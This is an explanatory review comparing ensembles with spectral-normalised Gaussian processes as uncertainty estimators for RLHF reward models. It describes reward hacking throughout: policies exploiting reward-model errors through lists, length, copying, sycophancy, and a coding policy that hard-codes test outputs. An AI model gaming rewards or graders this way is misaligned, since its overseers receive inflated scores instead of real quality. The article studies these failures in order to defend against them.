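# Distance-aware uncertainty for reward models: spectral-normalised Gaussian processes compared with ensembles

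## What is a reward model, and how does optimising against one go wrong?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number estimating how much people would like the response. Developers fit this network to human judgements, then train a language model, called the policy, to produce responses that score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its best-known weakness is reward hacking, in which the policy drifts towards responses that the reward model overrates, so the score rises without a matching gain in quality.

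One defence against reward hacking is to attach an uncertainty estimate to each score, so that training can discount scores based on little evidence. The estimate usually comes from an ensemble, a set of reward models whose disagreement indicates uncertainty. An alternative is an estimator whose uncertainty grows with a response's distance from the training data. The main candidate is the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which needs only one network. No published experiment appears to have compared the two directly for this purpose, so the case for either depends a good deal on what goes wrong during optimisation.

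### From comparisons to a score

The raw material is usually a set of comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt x and two responses and picks the better one. To turn such choices into scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, named after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has an underlying reward r, and that the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference:

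P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts the network to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of

−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

over the dataset.

Suppose the network currently gives A a reward of 1.5 and B a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1 and σ(1) ≈ 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 per cent of annotators would choose A. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.31 and the gradient step widens the gap between the rewards. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.31 and the step narrows the gap, with a gradient on each reward nearly three times as large (0.73 against 0.27). Adding 100 to both rewards would not change the probabilities or the losses, because comparisons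 determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt.

The network gives every response a score, whether the response resembles thousands of training examples or none. Nothing in this loss trains the network to indicate how much evidence supports that score.

### Putting the score to work

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling: draw n responses from the policy and keep the one with the highest score. The policy's weights do not change, but its effective output does, and the standard measure of how far it has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy π and a starting policy π₀, this is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x). It is zero when the two are identical and grows as π concentrates on responses that π₀ would rarely produce. For best-of-n the divergence is at most

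log n − (n − 1)/n,

a bound that Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, give alongside their account of the method. With n = 16 it comes to about 1.8 nats (units of natural logarithm), and with n = 1,000 to about 5.9. A great deal of extra sampling buys little extra movement.

Reinforcement learning changes the weights themselves. The usual objective is to find the policy π that maximises

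E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the expectation runs over prompts and the policy's own responses, and β sets the price of moving away from the starting policy. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, restate the known solution: the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(r/β) and renormalises. It follows that errors in the reward grow exponentially. If the reward model overrates one response by 2 points, the optimal policy inflates that response's odds against a correctly scored rival by a factor of 7 when β = 1, and by a factor of about 22,000 when β = 0.2.

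The KL term limits the damage by keeping the policy close to its starting point. However, Eisenstein and colleagues point out that it does not address the reward model's errors, and that it penalises a well-supported improvement as much as an exploit. Optimisation also shifts the reward model's inputs. The reward model learned from a fixed set of comparisons, but the policy keeps producing new kinds of response, so errors become more likely as the pressure to find them increases. Hahami and colleagues list sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and inflated length among the documented results.

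### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Detecting reward hacking requires a more trustworthy measure of quality than the reward model itself, and collecting enough human labels for this is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labels with scores from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they treated as the truth and called the gold reward. They used these scores to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred, and trained smaller reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90 per cent of the labels. During optimisation, the smaller model's score is the proxy reward being maximised, and the gold reward is used only to evaluate the result.

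As optimisation went on, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, levelled off and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward with two formulas, in which a and b are fitted constants (α and β in the paper):

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constant a describes the early gain, and b describes the damage that accumulates later. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b, at a height of a²/4b, so halving b doubles both the distance a policy can move before the gain starts to fall and the gain at that point. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less tidy because, as they acknowledge, its slope at the origin is infinite.

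Larger reward models had smaller values of b. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models barely beat chance. Larger policies did not over-optimise any sooner. Adding a KL penalty to the reinforcement learning runs had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same progress, so KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods.

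Independent noise in the proxy can explain why the gold reward lags behind it, but not why the gold reward falls. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting for a high proxy then raises the expected gold reward by half as much as the proxy, and further selection never lowers it. Gao and colleagues instead explain the decline by failures outside the training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a reward model may learn that length is good without limit, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after this stops improving them. They expect this mechanism to account for most of b, but they ran no experiment that isolates it. Whether they are right matters here because a distance-aware estimator is a remedy for this failure in particular.

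The gold reward is another network from the same family as the proxies, so errors they share would not show up. The set-up also does not capture any gap between what annotators chose and what they wanted.

Later work has extended and qualified this result. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar rise and fall in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. But this pattern is not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but because the ranking is still perfect, best-of-n under this proxy can do no systematic harm. The same paper cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which, depending on conditions, true reward may also improve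 throughout, decline at once, or decline and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the errors fall on the responses that optimisation favours.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for the amount of preference data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, log M or K. Raising K above log M therefore adds no gain and risks over-optimisation. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, raising M from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, the square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 99.0 per cent for log M and 57.1 per cent for growth in proportion to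 M. The data are therefore stronger evidence against fast growth than for the exact form of the law. The pattern held when labels were drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6 per cent of them.

If the law holds, five hundred times as many comparisons would raise the ceiling by only about 40 per cent. The theoretical ceiling applies however one uses the comparisons, so no uncertainty estimate could raise it, though a good one might help a policy get closer to it without overshooting. But the proof assumes that the quality of each response is an independent draw. Real reward models generalise from one response to similar ones, so their ceiling may be different.

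### Two kinds of uncertainty, and calibration

A reward model can be uncertain about a comparison for different reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real disagreement or noise. For example, if half of the annotators prefer a brisk answer to a question and half prefer an equally competent warm one, more labels would not change the split. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data, so more labels would reduce it. If a reward model's training comparisons contained no law, it has no basis for predicting which of two legal arguments annotators would prefer, even if they would agree almost unanimously.

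Both cases can produce the same prediction of 50 per cent, but they can be told apart by comparing the predictions of all the reward models that fit the data about equally well. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, gives the standard decomposition, in which the total variance of a preference label is the variance of the predicted probability across these models (epistemic) plus the average label variance within each model (aleatoric). If every model gives 0.5 for the brisk and warm answers, the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.25. If half of them give 0.9 for the first legal argument and half give 0.1, the total is still 0.25, but 0.16 of it is epistemic.

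Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that matters for reward hacking. If annotators disagree only because some prefer a brisk answer and others a warm one, a policy that picks either has not exploited the reward model. *RewardUQ* notes that, under the usual Bradley–Terry assumption, the annotator's choice is noisy but the reward is a fixed, unknown quantity, so all uncertainty about the reward is epistemic.

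Epistemic uncertainty should be greatest on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the model's training data. A forty-page report would be out of distribution for a reward model trained on short chat replies. A wrong answer of ordinary length, written in a confident, polished style, might be too, if the training comparisons seldom separated style from substance. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, cite a result from the hard subset of RM-Bench, a test that sets small differences in content against differences in style. A leading reward model with 8 billion parameters chose correctly 46.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

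Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated reward model gives a response an 80 per cent chance of being preferred, annotators prefer it about 80 per cent of the time. The common summary statistic, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between mean prediction and observed frequency in each bin, weighted by bin size. If half the predictions are 90 per cent but come true 80 per cent of the time, and the other half are 60 per cent and come true 60 per cent of the time, the error is 0.05.

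Standard training can harm calibration. Hahami and colleagues observe that it gives the same label to a preference held with 51 per cent confidence and one held with 99 per cent. Even a reward model that is well calibrated on held-out comparisons may be poorly calibrated on the responses that a policy produces after a few thousand steps of optimisation.

### Where learned reward models remain in use

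Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can use verifiable rewards instead of a scalar reward model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as keeping the RLHF objective but replacing the reward model with a correctness check, which gives a positive reward for a right answer and zero for a wrong one. Reward hacking was one motive for the change. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did not use neural reward models in its large-scale reasoning training because they had found such models prone to hacking.

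Tone, helpfulness and essay quality cannot be checked this way. For these, the alternative to a scalar reward model is a language-model judge, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, often against a rubric (a list of explicit criteria). Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, acting as a judge, scores 78.9 per cent on the hard subset of RM-Bench. A judge is slower than a scalar reward model because it generates a long passage for every verdict, whereas the reward model reads the text once and returns a number. Xu and colleagues consider the judge too slow to use on every response during training, so they use a fast learned model for most comparisons and send only the uncertain ones to the judge.

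DeepSeek has gone further and dropped scalar reward models in post-training, according to its report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It uses rules or test cases for tasks that are easy to verify, and a generative reward model guided by rubrics for the rest. The policy network itself serves as that reward model. This is one laboratory's practice. Hahami and colleagues, writing in June 2026, still describe a learned reward model with a KL penalty as the standard pipeline, though their research paper does not survey what companies use.

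Optimising against a rubric, a set of written criteria, can go wrong in the same way that Gao and colleagues found. In one medical training run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 per cent.

Programmed graders fail differently from learned reward models. Suppose a coding task gives reward whenever a program passes five tests, and the policy learns to return the five expected outputs without solving the problem. The grader ran as written, but its tests were a poor specification of the task. Because it wasn't learned from limited preference data, it has no epistemic uncertainty about preferences to measure. An ensemble of reward models or an SNGP therefore wouldn't help, and fixing the grader requires better tests.

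## What do ensembles of reward models catch, and what do they miss?

Every learned reward model has to score some kinds of response that its training comparisons barely cover, and the usual way to find them is with an ensemble. The ensemble's members often differ only in their random seed. They all fit the same comparisons, so they give similar scores to familiar kinds of response. The comparisons constrain scores less on unfamiliar kinds, so each member's score depends more on chance differences in its training. Members that disagree can't all be right, so wide disagreement is a sign of error.

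Eisenstein and colleagues found this pattern in reward models for TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and their summaries. On held-out comparisons, 25 models with 3 billion parameters each averaged 71.4 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet when two of them from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 summaries, the same summary came top only 40 per cent of the time. As the team trained a policy against one reward model, different reward models' rankings of its outputs grew less alike.

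Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, for a reason that takes two lines of algebra. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each member's error into a part c that all members share and a part u that belongs to that member alone. If these parts are independent and the ensemble has J members, then:

- variance of the error in the average score = Var(c) + Var(u)/J
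- expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

Adding members reduces the effect of individual errors on the average, but not the effect of the shared error. The expected disagreement, given in the second line, doesn't depend on the shared error. With five members and Var(u) = 1, the expected disagreement is always 0.8, but the error variance of the average is 0.2 if the members share no error and 1.2 if Var(c) = 1.

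Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic computed from the members' scores alone can reveal a shared error that varies from response to response. For example, five members that all score lists 2 points too high give the same scores as five accurate members would if lists really were 2 points better. Telling these cases apart requires either a separate measure of quality or an assumption about where errors occur. A distance-aware estimator assumes that errors are more likely far from the training data.

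### From several scores to one reward

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning both need a single score for each response, so an ensemble needs a rule for combining its members' scores. The table below applies five common rules to invented scores from five members. Response A has a true quality of 2 and scores of 2.0, 2.2, 1.8, 2.1 and 1.9. Response B has a true quality of 1.5 and scores of 6.0, 1.5, 1.0, 2.5 and 1.5, so one member badly overrates it. Response C has a true quality of 1 and scores of 5.1, 4.9, 5.0, 5.2 and 4.8, so every member overrates it.

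| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| Median | 2.00 | 1.50 | 5.00 |
| Minimum (worst case) | 1.80 | 1.00 | 4.80 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 1.86 | 0.68 | 4.86 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 1.99 | 0.85 | 4.99 |

The mean ranks B above A because one unusually high score raises B's average, while the other four rules rank A above B. Every rule ranks C first.

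Taking the minimum requires no tuning, but a good response gets a low score if even one member underrates it. The variance penalty has a coefficient, usually written λ. Its right value depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward doubles the standard deviation but quadruples the variance. A later section derives several of these rules from a common objective.

The rules can also fail when applied to models trained on comparisons, because comparisons fix rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. Two members can give the same difference in reward between any two responses while one scores every response 100 points higher. The minimum then always comes from the lower-scoring member, so the ensemble is equivalent to a single model. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a small term to the training loss, proportional to the square of the two responses'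 summed rewards, which pulls each pair's average reward towards zero. Rescaling each member's scores once across the whole dataset is not enough because, as Afrin and Shihab point out, offsets specific to a prompt can remain and inflate the measured disagreement.

### Two early tests

The first careful test of ensemble uncertainty in language reward models had poor results. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) built ensembles from copies of one pretrained language model, giving each copy a new random final layer and a different random half of the comparisons. They then used the ensembles for active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which examples people should label. If disagreement marks gaps in the data, labelling the comparisons with the most disagreement should improve the model more than labelling random ones. But with 4,096 labels drawn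 from a pool of 92,858 comparisons of summaries, no selection method significantly beat random choice.

Bad uncertainty estimates were only one possible cause, so Gleave and Irving checked the estimates directly. They trained a reward model on all the human data, treated its predicted probabilities as the truth, and trained ensembles on labels sampled from them. This let them measure both the ensemble's disagreement and its actual error on each comparison. The rank correlation between the two was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42, which accounts for about 13 per cent of the variation. The ensemble's average probabilities were still well calibrated, so good calibration on average does not mean that an ensemble can identify which of its predictions are wrong.

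Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model, and suggested pretraining several language models instead. However, they measured error on existing summaries and did not optimise a policy against the reward models.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles under that pressure in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* and got a much better result. They followed the synthetic design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy generated two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, the gold model labelled the preferred one, and the team trained proxy reward models of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters on those labels. They also made a second version of the dataset with 25 per cent of the labels flipped, to imitate disagreement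 among human annotators. The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and were trained on identical data, differing only in the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the data.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, scoring by the ensemble's minimum or with a variance penalty showed no over-optimisation, with or without label noise. Scoring by the mean led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy. All three rules beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30 per cent in final gold reward with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. These percentages depend on the gold model's arbitrary zero point, so the shape of the curves is better evidence than the size of the gain.

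Over-optimisation was harder to stop in reinforcement learning. Using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm for RLHF, Coste and colleagues found that the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 did stop it, without noticeably lowering the gold reward. With a single reward model, the KL penalty needed a weight of 0.2, which also held back the gold reward.

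Disagreement between ensemble members during training helps explain the gain. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised the mean reward, but only by about 20 per cent under the variance penalty. Maximising the mean evidently lets the policy drift towards responses that some members overrate, and the variance penalty limits this drift.

The two findings are compatible. Active learning relies on disagreement to identify the informative examples in a large pool of ordinary ones. Optimisation pushes towards extreme scores, where one member's large overestimate is easy to spot even if disagreement predicts error poorly elsewhere.

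Coste and colleagues also found that a fourth member helped noticeably and a fifth hardly at all. Correlated errors would limit the gains in this way. Afrin and Shihab show that if the members' errors have an average correlation of ρ, J members reduce the variance as much as J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones would. With ρ = 0.5, five members are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones, and adding more members can't raise this above two.

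### Varying the pretraining seed

If shared pretraining makes ensemble members err in similar ways, varying the pretraining should help. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by pretraining Google's T5 language models with five random seeds at each of three sizes: 220 million (base), 770 million (large) and 3 billion (XL) parameters. The seed set both the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model with five further seeds, giving 25 reward models for each combination of size and task. A pretrain ensemble combines five models with different pretraining seeds, while a finetune ensemble combines five that share a pretraining seed and differ only in their fine-tuning seed.

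The experiments used three tasks. For TL;DR and for Helpfulness, a set of conversations with an assistant, the reward models learned from human preferences. For XSum/NLI, the policy summarised news articles, and the reward model scored the summaries for factual consistency. That reward model was trained on judgements of whether one text follows from another. The main evaluation used scores from a larger T5 reward model (XXL), fine-tuned on the same data as the proxies.

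On TL;DR, the best of 64 summaries, chosen by the mean score of an XL pretrain ensemble, beat the starting policy on 90 per cent of prompts. The win rate was 87.3 per cent with a finetune ensemble and 85.3 per cent with the average single model. For the best of 32 Helpfulness responses, the win rates were 81.6 per cent with the pretrain ensemble, 80.5 per cent with the finetune ensemble and 77.9 per cent with the average single model.

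The extra benefit of pretrain ensembles comes from exposing more of each model's overestimation. On average, an XL model gave a reward of 2.88 to the summary it scored highest out of 64. Models with the same pretraining seed gave that summary 2.63, and models with other pretraining seeds gave it 2.35. A finetune ensemble therefore reveals only about half as much overestimation as a pretrain ensemble (0.25 compared with 0.53). Neither gap includes any overestimation shared by all 25 models.

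The rule for combining rewards mattered less than the choice of members. With the XL pretrain ensemble on TL;DR, win rates ranged from 88.3 per cent for the minimum to 90 per cent for the mean. A cautious rule helped only with the smallest models, where subtracting the standard deviation raised the win rate slightly, from 72.1 to 73.1 per cent. This differs from Coste and colleagues' noisy-label result, where only the mean led to over-optimisation. But they searched through up to 12,500 responses, and an outlier is far less likely to affect the result in a search of 64.

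Reinforcement learning moved the policy further and caused clear reward hacking. The table shows the judge's average reward on TL;DR as Eisenstein and colleagues lowered the KL penalty's weight β from 0.03 to 0.01. Both ensembles use the mean of their members' rewards. A weaker penalty lets the policy score higher on its own reward model, so a fall in the judge's score means the policy is exploiting that model's errors.

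| Reward model size | Average single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (220 million) | −0.46 → −1.78 | −0.46 → −1.31 | −0.34 → −0.82 |
| Large (770 million) | 1.51 → 1.43 | 1.66 → 1.56 | 1.85 → 2.04 |
| XL (3 billion) | 1.59 → 1.73 | 2.09 → 2.36 | 2.00 → 2.37 |

At the middle size, the extra freedom improved summaries only with the pretrain ensemble. At the smallest size, it made them worse even with the pretrain ensemble, though by the smallest amount. At the largest size, the two kinds of ensemble performed almost equally well, so on this task much of the advantage of separate pretraining had disappeared by 3 billion parameters.

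These scores may still be too high, because the judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models and could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the XL evaluation using PaLM-2, a prompted language model not trained on the preference data, as the judge. Ensembles still beat single models, but this evaluation showed more reward hacking in the reinforcement learning runs, with win rates falling as KL grew.

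An independent judge can bias the audit in the opposite direction. Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in a judge's scores looks exactly like an error shared by every member, because subtracting the judge's score from each member's score puts the same noise in every result. They propose using two judges whose errors are independent of each other and of the members' errors, then taking the covariance between the two sets of estimated errors, which removes the noise. An exact answer-checker paired with a language model would be a better choice than two closely related language models.

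### Five hacks that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for recurring faults in the outputs of policies trained against pretrain ensembles, and found five.

On Helpfulness, about 50 per cent of the policy's outputs were formatted as lists, compared with about 8 per cent of the responses in the preference data. On TL;DR, the summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. The longest run of text shared with the post grew from 28.2 to 49.1 characters on average. On XSum/NLI, training for factual consistency quickly made the summaries shorter, and fewer of them contained numbers.

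These faults probably have different causes. The TL;DR summaries that annotators preferred were slightly longer than the rejected ones and copied slightly more, so the reward models learned a weak but real pattern, which the policy then exaggerated far beyond the examples. Lists, however, were equally common overall among preferred and rejected responses, so comparing those rates would not have revealed a bias towards lists.

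The shorter news summaries may not reflect an error in the reward model. A summary with fewer claims and no figures has fewer places to be wrong, so a high score for factual consistency can be correct. The reward did not measure informativeness. Eisenstein and colleagues conjecture that ensembles gained little on this task because all the models could find this easy strategy. If the score was correct for what it measured, a better estimate of its uncertainty would not have prevented the shorter summaries.

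The evidence is also incomplete because the analysis of hacks used the mean reward, which ignores disagreement between members. For lists, the rise to about 50 per cent occurred when training against the ensemble and when training against three of its five members individually, so the members may have disagreed. Using the minimum reward or a variance penalty might therefore have limited the lists. This looks less likely for length and copying, because the trend appeared with all five members.

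Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the failures to how neural networks extrapolate. They cite a synthetic classification task in which ensembles gave sensible uncertainty near the boundary between two classes but too little uncertainty far from the training data. Optimisation can move a policy into such regions, where all ensemble members extend the same mistaken pattern.

Even when an ensemble's members disagree more as the policy moves away from the training data, the reward can keep rising after an uncertainty penalty is subtracted. Suppose each member's reward rises linearly with the length of a summary, and the slope has a mean of 0.01 per character and a standard deviation of 0.001 across members. Disagreement grows with length, but the mean reward grows ten times as fast. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves a reward that still rises by 0.009 per character without limit. Subtracting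 half the variance stops the rise, but only at 10,000 characters.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the same fault might affect other methods that lack distance awareness. They name Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of one network and measures how much its predictions vary, and epistemic neural networks, which feed a network an extra random input for the same purpose. They propose investigating two remedies, Gaussian processes and conformal prediction under covariate shift, which sets error margins when new inputs differ in a known way from the old ones. In one version of the paper, the citations for Gaussian processes include the 2020 paper by Liu and colleagues that introduced SNGP, as well as earlier work on learning preferences with Gaussian processes. Eisenstein and colleagues tested none of these remedies and did not measure how far the hacked outputs lay from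 the training data. A later section discusses whether distance would have flagged the five hacks.

### Cheaper ensembles

A pretrain ensemble repeats pretraining, the most compute-intensive stage of training, for every member, and even a finetune ensemble has to store and run several full networks. Most later work has tried to reduce this compute and memory use. The simplest method shares one network, or backbone, and gives each member its own final linear layer. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) gives the size of such an ensemble as M + kL parameters, where M is the size of the backbone, L is the size of one linear layer and k is the number of members. With an 8-billion-parameter backbone whose final vector has 4,096 numbers, five full copies need about 40 billion parameters, while five linear layers on a shared backbone add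 only about 20,000 to the original 8 billion.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested a reward model with three linear heads on a shared backbone, using a proxy of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion. Ordinary PPO produced the usual rise and fall in gold reward, and the three-headed model countered the decline. Sharing a backbone saves compute, but if the backbone maps two responses to the same final vector, each head must give both responses the same score, so the heads cannot disagree about which is better.

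Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets each ensemble member alter the backbone's internal processing without storing a full copy of it. It freezes the large pretrained weight matrices and trains a small correction to each. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on a different way of merging reward models, cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear layers.

But random initial values do not make LoRA members different enough. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) found that plain LoRA ensembles gave unsatisfactory uncertainty estimates, and attributed this to a lack of diversity. It adds a term to the training loss that favours a large nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. A large nuclear norm goes with high rank, so the term pushes the members' corrections in different directions,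 while a second term keeps the weights from growing to increase the norm. The uncertainty estimate is the standard deviation across members. The added term makes the members differ, but it is not designed to make them differ most where the reward is wrong.

Weight averaging saves the most computation. Developers fine-tune several reward models under different conditions and average their parameters into one network, which takes no more computation to run than a single model. *UMM-RM* credits this approach with better reliability on out-of-distribution inputs. However, the merged network returns only one score, so there is no disagreement between models from which to estimate uncertainty. Eisenstein and colleagues found that shared pretraining is a weakness, and they note that the work on LoRA ensembles and on weight averaging had varied only the fine-tuning, leaving the pretraining shared.

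### Would more diverse members be enough?

Recent theory supports ensembling, within limits. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a proxy is close enough to the gold reward on the starting policy's outputs, gains from optimising the proxy carry over to the gold reward. It then treats each ensemble member as a draw from a distribution, such as the possible results of repeated training runs, and derives how quickly the average of the members converges as more are added. But the average converges to the mean of that distribution, which may differ from the gold reward. If training runs overrate long summaries on average, a large ensemble will overrate them too.

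Drawing members from different model families should widen the distribution more than changing the seed does. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tried a version of this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its reward was the average log-probability that four language models from separate developers assigned to "Yes" when evaluating a solution. One was the Qwen model being trained as the policy, and the others were frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The combined reward was smoother than a single judge's, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, accuracy fell while the combined reward kept rising.

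These judges were general language models rather than reward models fitted to comparisons, and one of them was the policy itself. The experiment averaged their scores without penalising disagreement, so it cannot show whether the judges disagreed about the solutions that wrongly received high average scores. It does show that using judges with different developers, training data and architectures was not enough to stop reward hacking when their scores were averaged.

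## Do distance-aware methods beat ensembles outside reward modelling?

Distance-aware methods do not consistently beat ensembles outside reward modelling. In its developers' tests on text and image classifiers, SNGP ran only one network but came close to an ensemble of ten and sometimes beat it. In a later independent benchmark, it did worse than both an ensemble and an ordinary single network.

SNGP makes two changes to an ordinary network. Its output layer approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions become less certain as an input moves away from the training data. The layer measures that distance between hidden vectors, the lists of numbers that the network computes for each input before its output. Developers add spectral normalisation to limit how much the hidden layers distort those distances. It caps the largest singular value of each layer's weight matrix,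 which is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector.

### How to test an uncertainty estimate

The most direct test of distance awareness is out-of-distribution detection, which checks whether a model is more uncertain about unfamiliar inputs than about inputs like its training data. The usual score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5. Suppose three familiar inputs have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and three unfamiliar ones have 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The unfamiliar input has the higher uncertainty in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89.

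Another test measures calibration under shift. Researchers train a classifier on clean images, corrupt the test images with noise or blur, and compute the expected calibration error again. A low error doesn't by itself show that a classifier is useful, because one that gives each of ten equally common classes a 10 per cent chance on every image is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the classes apart.

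In selective prediction, the model declines to answer the cases it is most uncertain about. Suppose a classifier would get 80 of 100 cases right. If it rejects 20 cases, 15 of which it would have got wrong, its accuracy on the remaining 80 is 94 per cent. The summary score averages accuracy over all rejection rates, so a more accurate classifier tends to score higher even if its uncertainty estimates are no better.

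### SNGP on text

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) introduced SNGP in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* and tested it on CLINC, a dataset of requests to a digital assistant. They fine-tuned BERT-base, a pretrained language model, to recognise 150 kinds of request, then checked whether it could detect 1,500 requests that fitted none of them. The comparison ensemble had ten separately fine-tuned members. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) reported the same figures in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* and added an ensemble of SNGPs.

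| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 96.5 | 0.024 | 0.897 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 95.4 | 0.037 | 0.922 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 95.9 | 0.075 | 0.941 |
| SNGP | 96.6 | 0.014 | 0.969 |
| Ensemble of ten | 97.5 | 0.013 | 0.964 |
| Ensemble of SNGPs | 97.4 | 0.009 | 0.973 |

SNGP detected unfamiliar requests far better than the single network and about as well as the ensemble. Its lead of 0.005 over the ensemble is half the margin of error on either figure. The ensemble made about a quarter fewer mistakes than SNGP when classifying familiar requests. SNGP's clearest advantage over the ensemble was speed. It took 17 milliseconds per request, compared with 84 for the ensemble and 10 for the single network.

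### SNGP on images

The 2020 paper also reported tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. SNGP beat the ensemble in all four detection comparisons. For example, when networks trained on CIFAR-10 had to detect unfamiliar images of house numbers from the SVHN dataset, SNGP scored 0.990 and the ensemble 0.964. These figures are areas under the precision–recall curve, a metric similar to AUROC, and they rely on an uncertainty score that Liu and colleagues chose partly because it worked better for distance-aware models.

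The 2022 paper switched to AUROC and a more common uncertainty score, based on the probability of the most likely class. SNGP then led in only two of the four comparisons. The table also gives calibration error on corrupted images, including those from ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes.

| Test | Single network | SNGP | Ensemble of ten | Ensemble of SNGPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC: CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.946 | 0.960 | 0.947 | 0.967 |
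| AUROC: CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.902 | 0.914 | 0.920 |
| AUROC: CIFAR-100 against SVHN | 0.799 | 0.846 | 0.812 | 0.838 |
| AUROC: CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 0.795 | 0.798 | 0.814 | 0.819 |
| Calibration error: corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.153 | 0.099 | 0.092 | 0.042 |
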